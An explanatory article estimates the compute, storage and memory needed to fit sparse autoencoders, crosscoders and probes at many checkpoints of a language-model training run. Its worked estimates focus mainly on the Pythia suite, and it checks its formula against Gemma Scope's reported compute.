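# The cost of applying interpretability tools at every checkpoint of a training run

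## Checkpoints, sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and probes

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of small steps. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints (or "snapshots" in some papers). Interpretability research studies what a network represents internally and how those representations affect its output. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) observes that most such work with the tools described below has examined fully trained models. Researchers who want to know how a model acquired its internal features have to apply the same tools to many checkpoints of one training run, and the computation adds up quickly. For a small model, a thorough analysis can take more computation than the training did.

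A feature is, roughly, a pattern inside the model that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such as apostrophes or legal citations. The final weights don't show when a feature first appeared, whether it once responded to something else, or which other features vanished before training ended. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features have life history. And we should care* that this history matters even for understanding the finished model. They followed features through seven checkpoints of two small models and found that the rate at which new features appear falls about 40-fold within the first 1% of training. They then deleted about 50 long-lived features at once from each model. In the larger model, this raised the prediction error by 0.52 nats (the unit of the training loss). Deleting the same number of features from the same layers, with a similar rank at the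 end of training but a shorter history, raised it by only 0.14. In the smaller model, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57 nats, with overlapping error bars, so the evidence comes mostly from the larger model.

Features that persist across checkpoints also change. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, distinguish token-level features, which respond to one word such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to a family of related words. Token-level features are present at the first checkpoint, before the model has learned anything, while concept-level features form gradually. Some features change meaning during training. Even after a feature's meaning has settled, the direction that represents it in the model keeps drifting until late in training.

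### The Pythia suite

Most of this research uses Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI built for the purpose. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large public text collection, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. All the models went through their data in the same order, so a researcher can compare two sizes at the same step knowing that both were trained on the same text.

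Every training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which makes 2,097,152 tokens per step. Over 143,000 steps that comes to 299,892,736,000 tokens, or about 300 billion. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* lists 154 public checkpoints per model:

- step 0, the random weights before any training
- steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 512
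- every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000

Eleven of the 154 checkpoints fall before step 1,000, in the first 0.7% of training. This close spacing is useful because much of the reorganisation happens in that period. Ge and colleagues found that most features change direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions.

| Model | Layers | Numbers in one activation |
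|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5,120 |

With only one training run per model, researchers can't tell whether a feature's history is typical or an accident of that run. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, bringing the total to ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. Checking a result with these runs means analyzing up to ten times as many checkpoints.

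### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Pythia-160M, each activation has 768 numbers. Single positions in the vector (neurons) often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks and noted that it was unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

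*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents one feature. If only the first feature is active, with strength *t*, the activation is *t* times the first arrow, and measuring it along the three arrows gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives *t*, 0, 0, the correct strengths, so two dimensions can represent three features without loss when only one is active. But if all three features are active with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as when no features are active, so no method could tell the two cases apart. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one token.

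### Sparse autoencoders

Sparsity also gives researchers a chance of undoing superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned set called the dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, which from here on means a direction together with the inputs that activate it.

Write *a* for an activation. The encoder turns it into a list *f* of feature strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation *â*:

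$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which is how most features come to be switched off. The vector *dᵢ* is the decoder direction of feature *i*, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, and its length ‖*dᵢ*‖ is the decoder norm. The matrix *W* and the offsets *b* are learned, as are the directions. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

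$$\|a-\hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by the constant λ. Without the decoder norm in the penalty, training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each token.

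Here is one activation, (3.1, 1.6, 0.1), passing through a toy dictionary with four features and no decoder offset.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder score | Strength after ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.9 | 1.9 | (1.9, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1.5 | 0 | none |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 0 | none |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) |

The two active features add up to (3.1, 1.6, 0). The reconstruction misses the last coordinate by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (1.9 + 2.0) = 0.39, and the total loss is 0.40. Features 1, 2 and 3 could have rebuilt the activation perfectly, with strengths 3.1, 1.6 and 0.1, but the penalty alone would have been 0.48, so training favors the sparser description despite its small error.

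Real dictionaries are far larger. The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the dimension of the activations. Stecher and colleagues used a factor of 64, which gives 49,152 features for Pythia-160M, with 32 active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, and some do. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responds only to apostrophes. When they removed it, the next token whose score fell most was "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English.

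### Measuring the quality of a dictionary

Two numbers accompany nearly every SAE. L0 is the average number of features active per token (the toy example has an L0 of 2 on its single token). Explained variance is the share of the variation among activations that the dictionary reproduces:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\hat{a}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\bar{a}\|^2}$$

Here *ā* is the average activation and 𝔼 is the average over tokens. A good dictionary has high explained variance and low L0. Either is easy to improve by making the other worse, so a figure for one means little without the other.

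Explained variance can also greatly overstate how good a dictionary is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that in many models a few very large values put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, which gives it a high score. One of the paper's dictionaries, for Qwen-2.5-7B, explains 99.96% of the variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, the dominant direction holds 93.4% of the variance. By the paper's formula, the unexplained share outside that direction is then about 1/(1 − 0.934), or 15, times the reported one, so a dictionary that explains 99% of the total variance would miss about 15% of the rest. The dominant direction's share may differ between early and late checkpoints, so equal scores at two checkpoints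 need not mean equally good dictionaries.

A good reconstruction does not prove that the SAE found the right features. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data in which the experimenters chose all 3,200 true directions. Two common kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. That setting was unusually hard, and recovery was better when some features occurred much more often than others, as they surely do in language. Still, a claim that a particular feature is real needs evidence beyond reconstruction quality.

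### Crosscoders and probes

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes in activations from several sources and reconstructs all of them from one shared list of feature strengths. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, uses a crosscoder to compare two models, and Ge and colleagues adapted the method to compare checkpoints of one training run. In their version, each feature has a separate decoder direction at every checkpoint. The norm of that direction is near zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so the norms track the feature's rise and decline.

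A probe is much simpler. The researcher chooses a property in advance, such as whether the text is in French, labels some examples, and trains a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in a readable form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that even networks with random weights make many properties of their input linearly readable, so researchers need to compare a probe that works at step 10,000 with one at step 0 before crediting training with the result. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information in superposition that other methods can recover.

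### Cost and numbering

An ordinary SAE covers one layer of one checkpoint. The weights and activations differ at every checkpoint, so the researcher has to run text through the model again each time to collect the activations (called harvesting) and then fit a new dictionary to them. Covering every layer of every public checkpoint of Pythia-160M would take 12 × 154 = 1,848 dictionaries. None of the studies above attempted close to that many. Stecher and colleagues fitted dictionaries at four layers and seven checkpoints per model, and Ge and colleagues used one layer and 32 checkpoints to limit the amount of training.

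Training all 1,848 SAEs would still not show how any feature developed, because separately trained dictionaries don't share a numbering. Feature 4 in the toy example could just as well have been feature 1. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling a dictionary's entries leaves its function unchanged, and that two SAEs that start from different random weights will generally order their features differently. Feature 812 at step 10,000 therefore has no particular relation to feature 812 at step 20,000.

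Sorting the entries wouldn't make the dictionaries match, because their contents differ too. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of the finished Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order and only the random starting weights changed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single counterpart in the other SAE (1 means identical directions). Only 42% of features qualified, and only 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Delisle and Tan, who compare decoder directions alone and let several features share a counterpart, report 44% to 68% across their models. The rate clearly depends on the setup, but none of these figures is close to full agreement.

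*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that fail to recur across seeds contribute little individually to reconstruction or prediction, and that the low-dimensional spaces they span do recur. This helps with understanding what a layer represents overall, but much less with following one named feature through training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) ran into this difficulty with dictionaries fitted to Pythia-160M's readout, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Neither 32 separate dictionaries, one per checkpoint, nor a single dictionary from the final checkpoint gave a feature numbering that stayed consistent throughout training at low L0.

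When a feature at one checkpoint has no counterpart at the next, the model may have lost the feature, or the sparse autoencoder trained on the later checkpoint may have divided up the same activations differently.

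## How the compute adds up over a training run

Fitting an SAE with an expansion factor of 128 to every layer of Pythia-160M at every public checkpoint would take about nine times as much computation as training the model did. This estimate counts individual multiplications and additions because their number doesn't depend on the hardware. Changing a few numbers in the calculation gives an estimate for another model.

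### Counting the operations

The calculation needs the following quantities:

- *N*, the number of weights in the language model, leaving out the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores
- *D*, the number of tokens in pretraining
- *T*, the token budget, meaning the number of tokens whose activations train one dictionary
- *L*, the number of layers, and *d*, the number of values in one activation
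- *F*, the number of features in a dictionary, and *e* = *F*/*d*, the expansion factor

To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by a value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per weight. Training also requires a backward pass to compute how each weight should change. This takes about 4 operations per weight, 2 to compute the change and 2 to pass the error signal back to the previous layer. Pretraining a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

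Harvesting needs only the forward pass, because it leaves the model unchanged. It takes about 2*NT* operations per checkpoint. One pass produces the activations of every layer, so harvesting all the layers takes no more operations than harvesting the last one.

An SAE's encoder and decoder each have *dF* weights. Training it takes 6 operations per weight per token, like any other network, for a total of 12*dFT* operations per layer.

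A standard transformer layer has about 12*d*² weights, 4*d*² in its attention matrices and 8*d*² in its feed-forward network, so *N* ≈ 12*Ld*². Since *F* = *ed*, one dictionary at every layer costs 12*L* · *d* · *ed* · *T* = *eNT*. Adding the harvesting and dividing by the cost of pretraining gives the share per checkpoint:

$$\frac{2NT + eNT}{6ND} = \frac{T}{D}\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{e}{6}\right)$$

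The 1/3 term is the compute for harvesting, and the *e*/6 term is the compute for training the dictionaries. A dictionary has 2*ed*² weights and the layer it describes has 12*d*², so *e*/6 is also the size of the dictionary relative to its layer. At an expansion factor of 128, the dictionary is about 21 times as large as the layer. Analyzing one checkpoint still takes less compute than training the model, but only because the dictionary trains on far fewer tokens.

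### Two Pythia models

The largest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has 98,304 features, an expansion factor of 128. They trained it on 800 million tokens, using activations from one layer at 32 checkpoints. A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint, so by this count it needs as many operations as 32 separate SAEs of the same size.

With *T* = 0.8 billion and *D* = 300 billion, *T*/*D* is 0.267%. Multiplying by 128/6 gives 5.7% of pretraining for dictionaries at all 12 layers of one checkpoint. Harvesting adds 0.09%. The rest is multiplication:

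| Model and scope | Features per dictionary | Dictionaries | Fitting, share of pretraining | Harvesting, share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 1 layer, 32 checkpoints | 98,304 | 32 | 15% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M, 12 layers, 32 checkpoints | 98,304 | 384 | 182% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M, 12 layers, 154 checkpoints | 98,304 | 1,848 | 876% | 14% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1 layer, 32 checkpoints | 32,768 | 32 | 0.4% | 3% |

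If a researcher covers all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, the analysis overtakes pretraining after about 17 of the 154 checkpoints (100% divided by 5.8%).

These amounts of compute are still modest in absolute terms. Pretraining Pythia-160M takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which one Nvidia H100 graphics processor running at half its peak speed could finish in about 86 hours. The 1,848 dictionaries would take the same processor about a month. A large company could easily afford this, but the expense would matter to a university group that wants to repeat the analysis with different settings.

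In the table, the added compute looks much smaller for Pythia-6.9B as a share of pretraining. Ge and colleagues gave it only 32,768 features, an expansion factor of 8 over its 4,096-value activations, and one layer is a smaller part of a 32-layer model than of a 12-layer one. Fitting the dictionary for all 32 checkpoints together takes 0.4% of pretraining compute, and harvesting accounts for nearly all of the 3% total.

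### What the formula leaves out

Leaving out the embeddings matters for a model as small as Pythia-160M. The formula for *N* gives 85 million weights and omits the 75 million or so in the embeddings. Half of those are in the input table, where looking up a vector takes almost no computation, but the other half form the readout, which takes as much computation per weight as any other matrix. Counting the readout raises the estimated pretraining compute by about 45% and moves the break-even point from 17 checkpoints to about 25. For Pythia-6.9B, the increase in compute is only about 3%.

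The rule of 6 operations per weight also omits the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add to the compute needed for pretraining on long sequences. The 12 in 12*dFT* is slightly too high. Nothing before the encoder needs training, so the error signal can stop there, which leaves 10*dFT*. All of these corrections lower the estimated compute for the analysis relative to pretraining, but none of them changes the order of magnitude.

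The harvesting term covers a full forward pass. A researcher who studies only the middle layer can stop the pass halfway and save about half the harvesting compute. This saving is worthwhile for Pythia-6.9B but makes little difference for Pythia-160M, where training the dictionary takes over five times as much compute as harvesting, even for a single layer. The formula also includes only one harvest per checkpoint. Anyone who trains several dictionaries on the same activations must either store the activations, which takes a lot of disk space, or harvest them again.

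The assumption with the largest effect is that the software uses dense kernels, routines that carry out every multiplication, including those by zero. In a sparse dictionary, almost all feature strengths are zero on any given token. The encoder still has to score every feature to find the active ones, which takes 2*dFT*. The remaining steps could in principle skip the inactive features, so ideal sparse software would cut the fitting compute from 12*dFT* to a little over 2*dFT*. For all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, the break-even point would then be about 96 checkpoints instead of 17.

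Real savings are smaller, because graphics processors handle scattered entries less efficiently than full matrices. But the technique works at scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used sparse kernels to train dictionaries that span several layers of a model at once. The number of operations grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, rather than with its square as it would have with dense kernels.

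### Larger models and longer training runs

If a researcher fits a dictionary at every layer and keeps the expansion factor and token budget fixed, the analysis takes the same share of pretraining compute for a model of any size, because the number of weights *N* does not appear in the final formula. Covering all the layers of Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints with an expansion factor of 128 would take about 185% of its pretraining compute, the same share as for Pythia-160M but 76 times as many operations.

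The share falls with model size only if the researcher economizes in some way as the model grows. Keeping the number of features *F* fixed makes *e* = *F*/*d* smaller in a wider model. Studying one layer divides the fitting cost by *L*, and deeper models have more layers. For a single layer, the fitting share per checkpoint is

$$\frac{T}{D}\cdot\frac{F}{6Ld}$$

The fitting share is 43 times smaller for the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder than for the Pythia-160M crosscoder, because its expansion factor is 16 times smaller and its model has 2.7 times as many layers. The harvesting share, *T*/3*D*, is the same for both models, because the compute needed to run a model grows in proportion to the compute needed to train it.

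If a researcher studies *k* of the *L* layers, harvesting therefore takes more compute than fitting whenever *ek* is less than 2*L*. For the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder, *ek* is 8 and 2*L* is 64, so harvesting takes more. For the Pythia-160M crosscoder, *ek* is 128 and 2*L* is 24, so fitting takes more. A faster way to fit dictionaries would thus save little compute in the Pythia-6.9B analysis. A probe has only about *d* weights, so nearly all of its compute goes to harvesting.

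The small dictionary for the larger model is a compromise, however. Ge and colleagues found that the Pythia-6.9B features account for a smaller proportion of the available dimensions than the Pythia-160M features do, and they suspect that 32,768 features are too few. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) trained SAEs on a series of increasingly large models built like GPT-4. With the number of active features held constant, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. The 3% figure for Pythia-6.9B is therefore low partly because the analysis is coarser.

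If pretraining is longer (*D* grows) and *T* stays the same, each checkpoint's share of the pretraining compute falls in proportion. Pythia's 300 billion tokens is a short run by recent standards. Google trained Gemma 2 9B, released in 2024, on 8 trillion. If someone trained Pythia-160M on that many, all 12 layers of one checkpoint would take 0.2% of the pretraining compute instead of 5.8%, and it would take about 460 checkpoints to equal the compute used for pretraining.

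But longer runs usually produce more checkpoints. Suppose that developers save one every Δ tokens and a researcher analyzes all of them. There are then *D*/Δ checkpoints, *D* cancels, and the total share is

$$\frac{T}{\Delta}\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{e}{6}\right)$$

Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, apart. With the settings above, analyzing all of them takes about 830% of the compute used for pretraining, however long the training lasts. To bring that below 100%, a researcher would have to cut the token budget from 800 million to about 97 million or save compute another way, such as by initializing each dictionary from the previous one. Longer training therefore lowers the percentage only for researchers who analyze a fixed number of checkpoints, rather than following features at a fixed interval.

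### Checking the formula against Gemma Scope

We can test the formula against the compute actually used for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe more than 400 SAEs, which cover three positions within every layer of the 2B and 9B models, plus a few layers of the 27B model. They trained versions of each at different sparsity levels, for a total of over 2,000.

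We can check the 12*dFT* term against one timing. Training a dictionary with 131,072 features on a batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's AI processors, and Lieberum and colleagues put the utilization at about 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. Each activation in the 9B model has 3,584 values, so the formula gives 12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 4,096, or 2.3 × 10¹³ operations. At a peak of 123 trillion operations per second each, eight chips could perform 4.4 × 10¹³ operations in 45 milliseconds. The formula therefore implies 52% utilization, close to the reported 50.8%.

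Two published figures for the total compute used to train the Gemma Scope SAEs agree. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute Google spent on a larger model to generate training targets for the 9B one. With 9 billion weights and 8 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². Lieberum and colleagues put the total at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. With 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, 20% comes to 6.3 × 10²².

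Applying 12*dFT* to the published list of dictionaries gives the following, for a single sparsity level:

| Dictionaries | Tokens for each | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 9B model, 131,072 features, every layer and position | 8 billion | 6.0 × 10²¹ |
| 2B and 9B models, about 1 million features, three layers each | 16 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| 2B model, 65,536 features, every layer and position | 8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
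| All others | 4 or 8 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

The sum is 1.2 × 10²². With about five sparsity levels per dictionary (2,000 divided by 400), it rises to 6.0 × 10²², and harvesting adds about 2%. The estimate is within 10% of both reported figures, so the calculation appears reliable for large projects, at least when the settings are known.

The 15% figure covers only the finished models. Repeating the whole project at seven checkpoints would take more compute than training Gemma 2 9B did. This comparison somewhat overstates the compute needed for the 9B model, because the project also covered other model sizes. By the formula, the 9B model accounts for about three quarters of the operations, so a suite for that model alone would take about 11% of its training compute, and repeating it at nine checkpoints would take about as much compute as training the model.

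Nine is fewer than the 17 for Pythia-160M, even though the dictionaries are smaller relative to the model and the pretraining run was 27 times as long. This is partly because most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on 5 to 10 times as many tokens as the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues. The rest of the difference comes from the number of dictionaries per layer. Training a single dictionary with 131,072 features at each layer of Gemma 2 9B, at one position and one sparsity level, would take under 0.5% of the pretraining compute, and Google DeepMind used over 30 times that amount.

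### Positions, sparsity levels and seeds

Most projects train more than one dictionary per layer, which multiplies the compute needed. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B for *Llama Scope*, using expansion factors of 8 and 32 at each of four positions in all 32 layers. With equal token budgets, this takes 4 × (8 + 32)/8 = 20 times as much compute as training one dictionary per layer at a factor of 8. They published the SAEs partly so that other groups wouldn't have to train them again, but the suite covers only one checkpoint, and a researcher who studies training needs dozens.

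For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained 12 SAEs for every layer of five sizes of the newer Gemma 3 models, one for each combination of three positions, two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels. They also trained a second kind of dictionary at each layer and used a wider range of settings at four selected layers per model. They note that comprehensive suites still take a lot of resources compared with simpler techniques such as probes.

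Researchers vary the sparsity level because nobody knows the right one in advance. In older SAEs the penalty constant λ controls L0 only indirectly, so finding a setting that gives an L0 of 50, for example, can take several training runs. The TopK method removes that search, which Gao and colleagues list among its main advantages. McDougall and colleagues get a similar effect with a penalty that pulls L0 towards a chosen target. Neither method identifies the best L0, so a careful study still compares several.

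Using more random seeds also multiplies the compute. An SAE's features depend partly on its random starting weights, so checking whether a feature's history is an artifact of one SAE requires training others from different seeds. This takes enough compute that even Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for only one combination of size and sparsity in each group of SAEs, and only at the selected layers. Repeating the analysis on all ten PolyPythias runs of a model multiplies the compute for both harvesting activations and fitting SAEs by ten.

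Besides the 98,304-feature crosscoder, Ge and colleagues trained four smaller ones at the middle layer of Pythia-160M, with expansion factors of 8, 16, 32 and 64. They also trained crosscoders with a factor of 32 at the other 11 layers. All of them used 800 million tokens and 32 checkpoints. By the formula, the five at the middle layer took 29% as much compute as pretraining, the 11 others took 42%, and one harvest took 3%. The total is 74%, even though the study used one penalty setting for its main results and no repeated seeds. This excludes the separate SAEs that they trained at each checkpoint for comparison, as well as any trial runs.

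Training the largest crosscoder at five sparsity levels, with three seeds each, would raise the compute for that crosscoder alone from 15% of pretraining compute to about 230%. A group on a fixed budget would have to choose between these repeated runs and covering more checkpoints.

### How many tokens a dictionary needs

The token budget, treated as fixed so far, in practice depends on the dictionary size *F*. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes until their error stopped improving, and found that the number of tokens needed grew roughly as *F* to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4.

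Since the compute needed for fitting is proportional to *F* × *T*, it then grows as *F* to the power 1.6 or 1.65. Doubling the number of features roughly triples the compute. A dictionary with ten times as many features needs four to four and a half times as many tokens, and so 40 to 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend has to break eventually, because if tokens kept growing more slowly than features, each feature would end up with almost no examples to learn from. The compute needed for very large dictionaries may therefore rise even faster.

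Instead of training until the error stops improving, researchers can look for the combination of features and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, takes this approach and gives 200,000 training steps with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens as a reasonable default. That is 410 or 819 million tokens, so the 800 million in the Pythia example is at the upper end of that range. A smaller dictionary trained for longer can be a better use of a fixed compute budget. The notes describe cases in which halving the number of features and training for twice as long, with the same total compute, changed the error by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

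Ge and colleagues used the same 800 million tokens for every dictionary size, from 6,144 features to 98,304. If the exponent of 0.6 applies to their crosscoders, the largest needs 5.3 times as many tokens as the smallest to get equally close to its best possible error. If 800 million tokens is just enough for the smallest, the largest would need about 4.2 billion, and the compute to train it would rise from 15% of pretraining compute to 80%. If 800 million is enough for the largest, the smallest needed only about 150 million. The exponent comes from a different model and a different type of dictionary, so these numbers are only a guide to how much the token budget could matter.

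Undertraining is a particular risk in a study of many checkpoints, because that is when researchers are most tempted to cut *T*. A feature that appears on one token in a million occurs about 800 times in 800 million tokens, but only about 100 times in 100 million. Cutting *T* would therefore affect rare features first. If a rare feature was then missing at some checkpoints, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had lost it.

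### Dictionaries that contain every feature

All of these estimates are for dictionaries that miss many features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set. They expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model had.

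Some of the compute in those runs was wasted. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead by the end of training, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. With dense kernels, a dead feature takes as much compute as a live one. Better training methods have since reduced this problem. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4 in which only 7% of the features were dead. But that dictionary still left out a lot of what GPT-4 uses. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

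Templeton and colleagues also found that, as the compute budget grows, the best number of features rises somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Within the range they tested, additional compute should therefore go mostly into larger dictionaries.

According to the formula, when *e* is about 6*D*/*T*, analyzing a single checkpoint takes as much compute as training the model did. For Pythia-160M with 800 million tokens, that is an expansion factor of about 2,250, or 1.7 million features per layer. For Gemma 2 9B, with the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for their widest dictionaries, it is about 15 million features per layer. A dictionary that proved too small for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, more than twice that number.

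## Storing activations and fitting the dictionary in memory

Training a dictionary also takes disk space for the activations and processor memory for the dictionary. A joint dictionary, such as a crosscoder that covers many checkpoints, needs far more of both than separate dictionaries do, even though it takes the same number of operations.

### Saving activations or recomputing them

A researcher can run the model over the text once and save every activation to disk, or run the model alongside the dictionary and discard each activation after use. Saved activations take up much more space than the text. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token fits in 2 bytes and 800 million tokens take 1.6 GB. An activation in Pythia-160M has 768 values. At 2 bytes per value, the activations for the same text take 1.2 TB per layer.

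| One layer, 800 million tokens | Activations, one checkpoint | Activations, 32 checkpoints | Weights of all 32 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.2 TB | 39 TB | 10 GB |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.6 TB | 210 TB | 440 GB |

A researcher who trains a separate SAE for each checkpoint can save that checkpoint's activations, train on them and delete them before starting the next, so the disk never holds more than one checkpoint's worth. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of all 32 checkpoints for the same token, so it needs them together. The researcher must either store the full 39 or 210 TB or keep all 32 models running at once. That is easy with Pythia-160M, but for Pythia-6.9B the weights alone would need six 80 GB H100s, or about half as many if each model runs only up to its middle layer.

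A compromise is to run the checkpoints one after another on 10 million tokens, train on those activations, and repeat. For Pythia-6.9B, this needs 2.6 TB of disk space at a time, but each checkpoint's weights have to be loaded 80 times, for a total of 35 TB read.

Ge and colleagues read saved activations from disk for their crosscoders. Their team maintains OpenMOSS's training library, *Llamascopium*. Its introductory example instead computes activations during training, and trains an ordinary SAE on Pythia-160M for 800 million tokens.

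Saving activations makes sense when several dictionaries will use them. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them once more. They wanted to be able to retrain SAEs with different sparsity levels. They would recompute the activations instead if disk space were limited, if the disks were too slow, or if they knew the exact settings in advance. A checkpoint study may well meet the last condition, because a researcher can choose the settings at one checkpoint and train a single dictionary at each of the others.

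Disk speed is a problem because an SAE does little computation per activation. In the Gemma Scope timing used earlier, a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds. Each activation had 3,584 values at 4 bytes each, so the disks had to supply 1.3 GB per second to one SAE. Lieberum and colleagues set up shared servers that read each batch once and passed it to all the SAEs training on the same layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training dictionaries that span several layers, takes another approach and keeps saved activations in compressed chunks, which it loads as needed.

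Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations for Gemma Scope. For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 PB, roughly five times as much. The 210 TB for Pythia-6.9B is about 1% of the Gemma Scope figure, but it covers only one position in one layer, and it uses a tenth of Gemma Scope's usual token budget and half the bytes per value. Saving the full Gemma Scope data at seven checkpoints would take about 157 PB.

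Larger models produce larger activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model. The activations took up 33 TB after compression. At 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-processor machine, ten machines would take six hours to collect them. Repeating this for 32 checkpoints would take the ten machines eight days and produce about 1 PB.

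### Saving fewer activations or compressing them

Training can also make several passes over a smaller set of saved activations. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained 96 SAEs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each dictionary size, they held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were distinct. Explained variance rose quickly with the number of distinct tokens and then levelled off. The smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance was 8 to 64 times smaller than the token budget. With a budget of 1.28 billion tokens, a dictionary with about 16,000 features needed 20 million distinct tokens, and one with about 128,000 needed 160 million.

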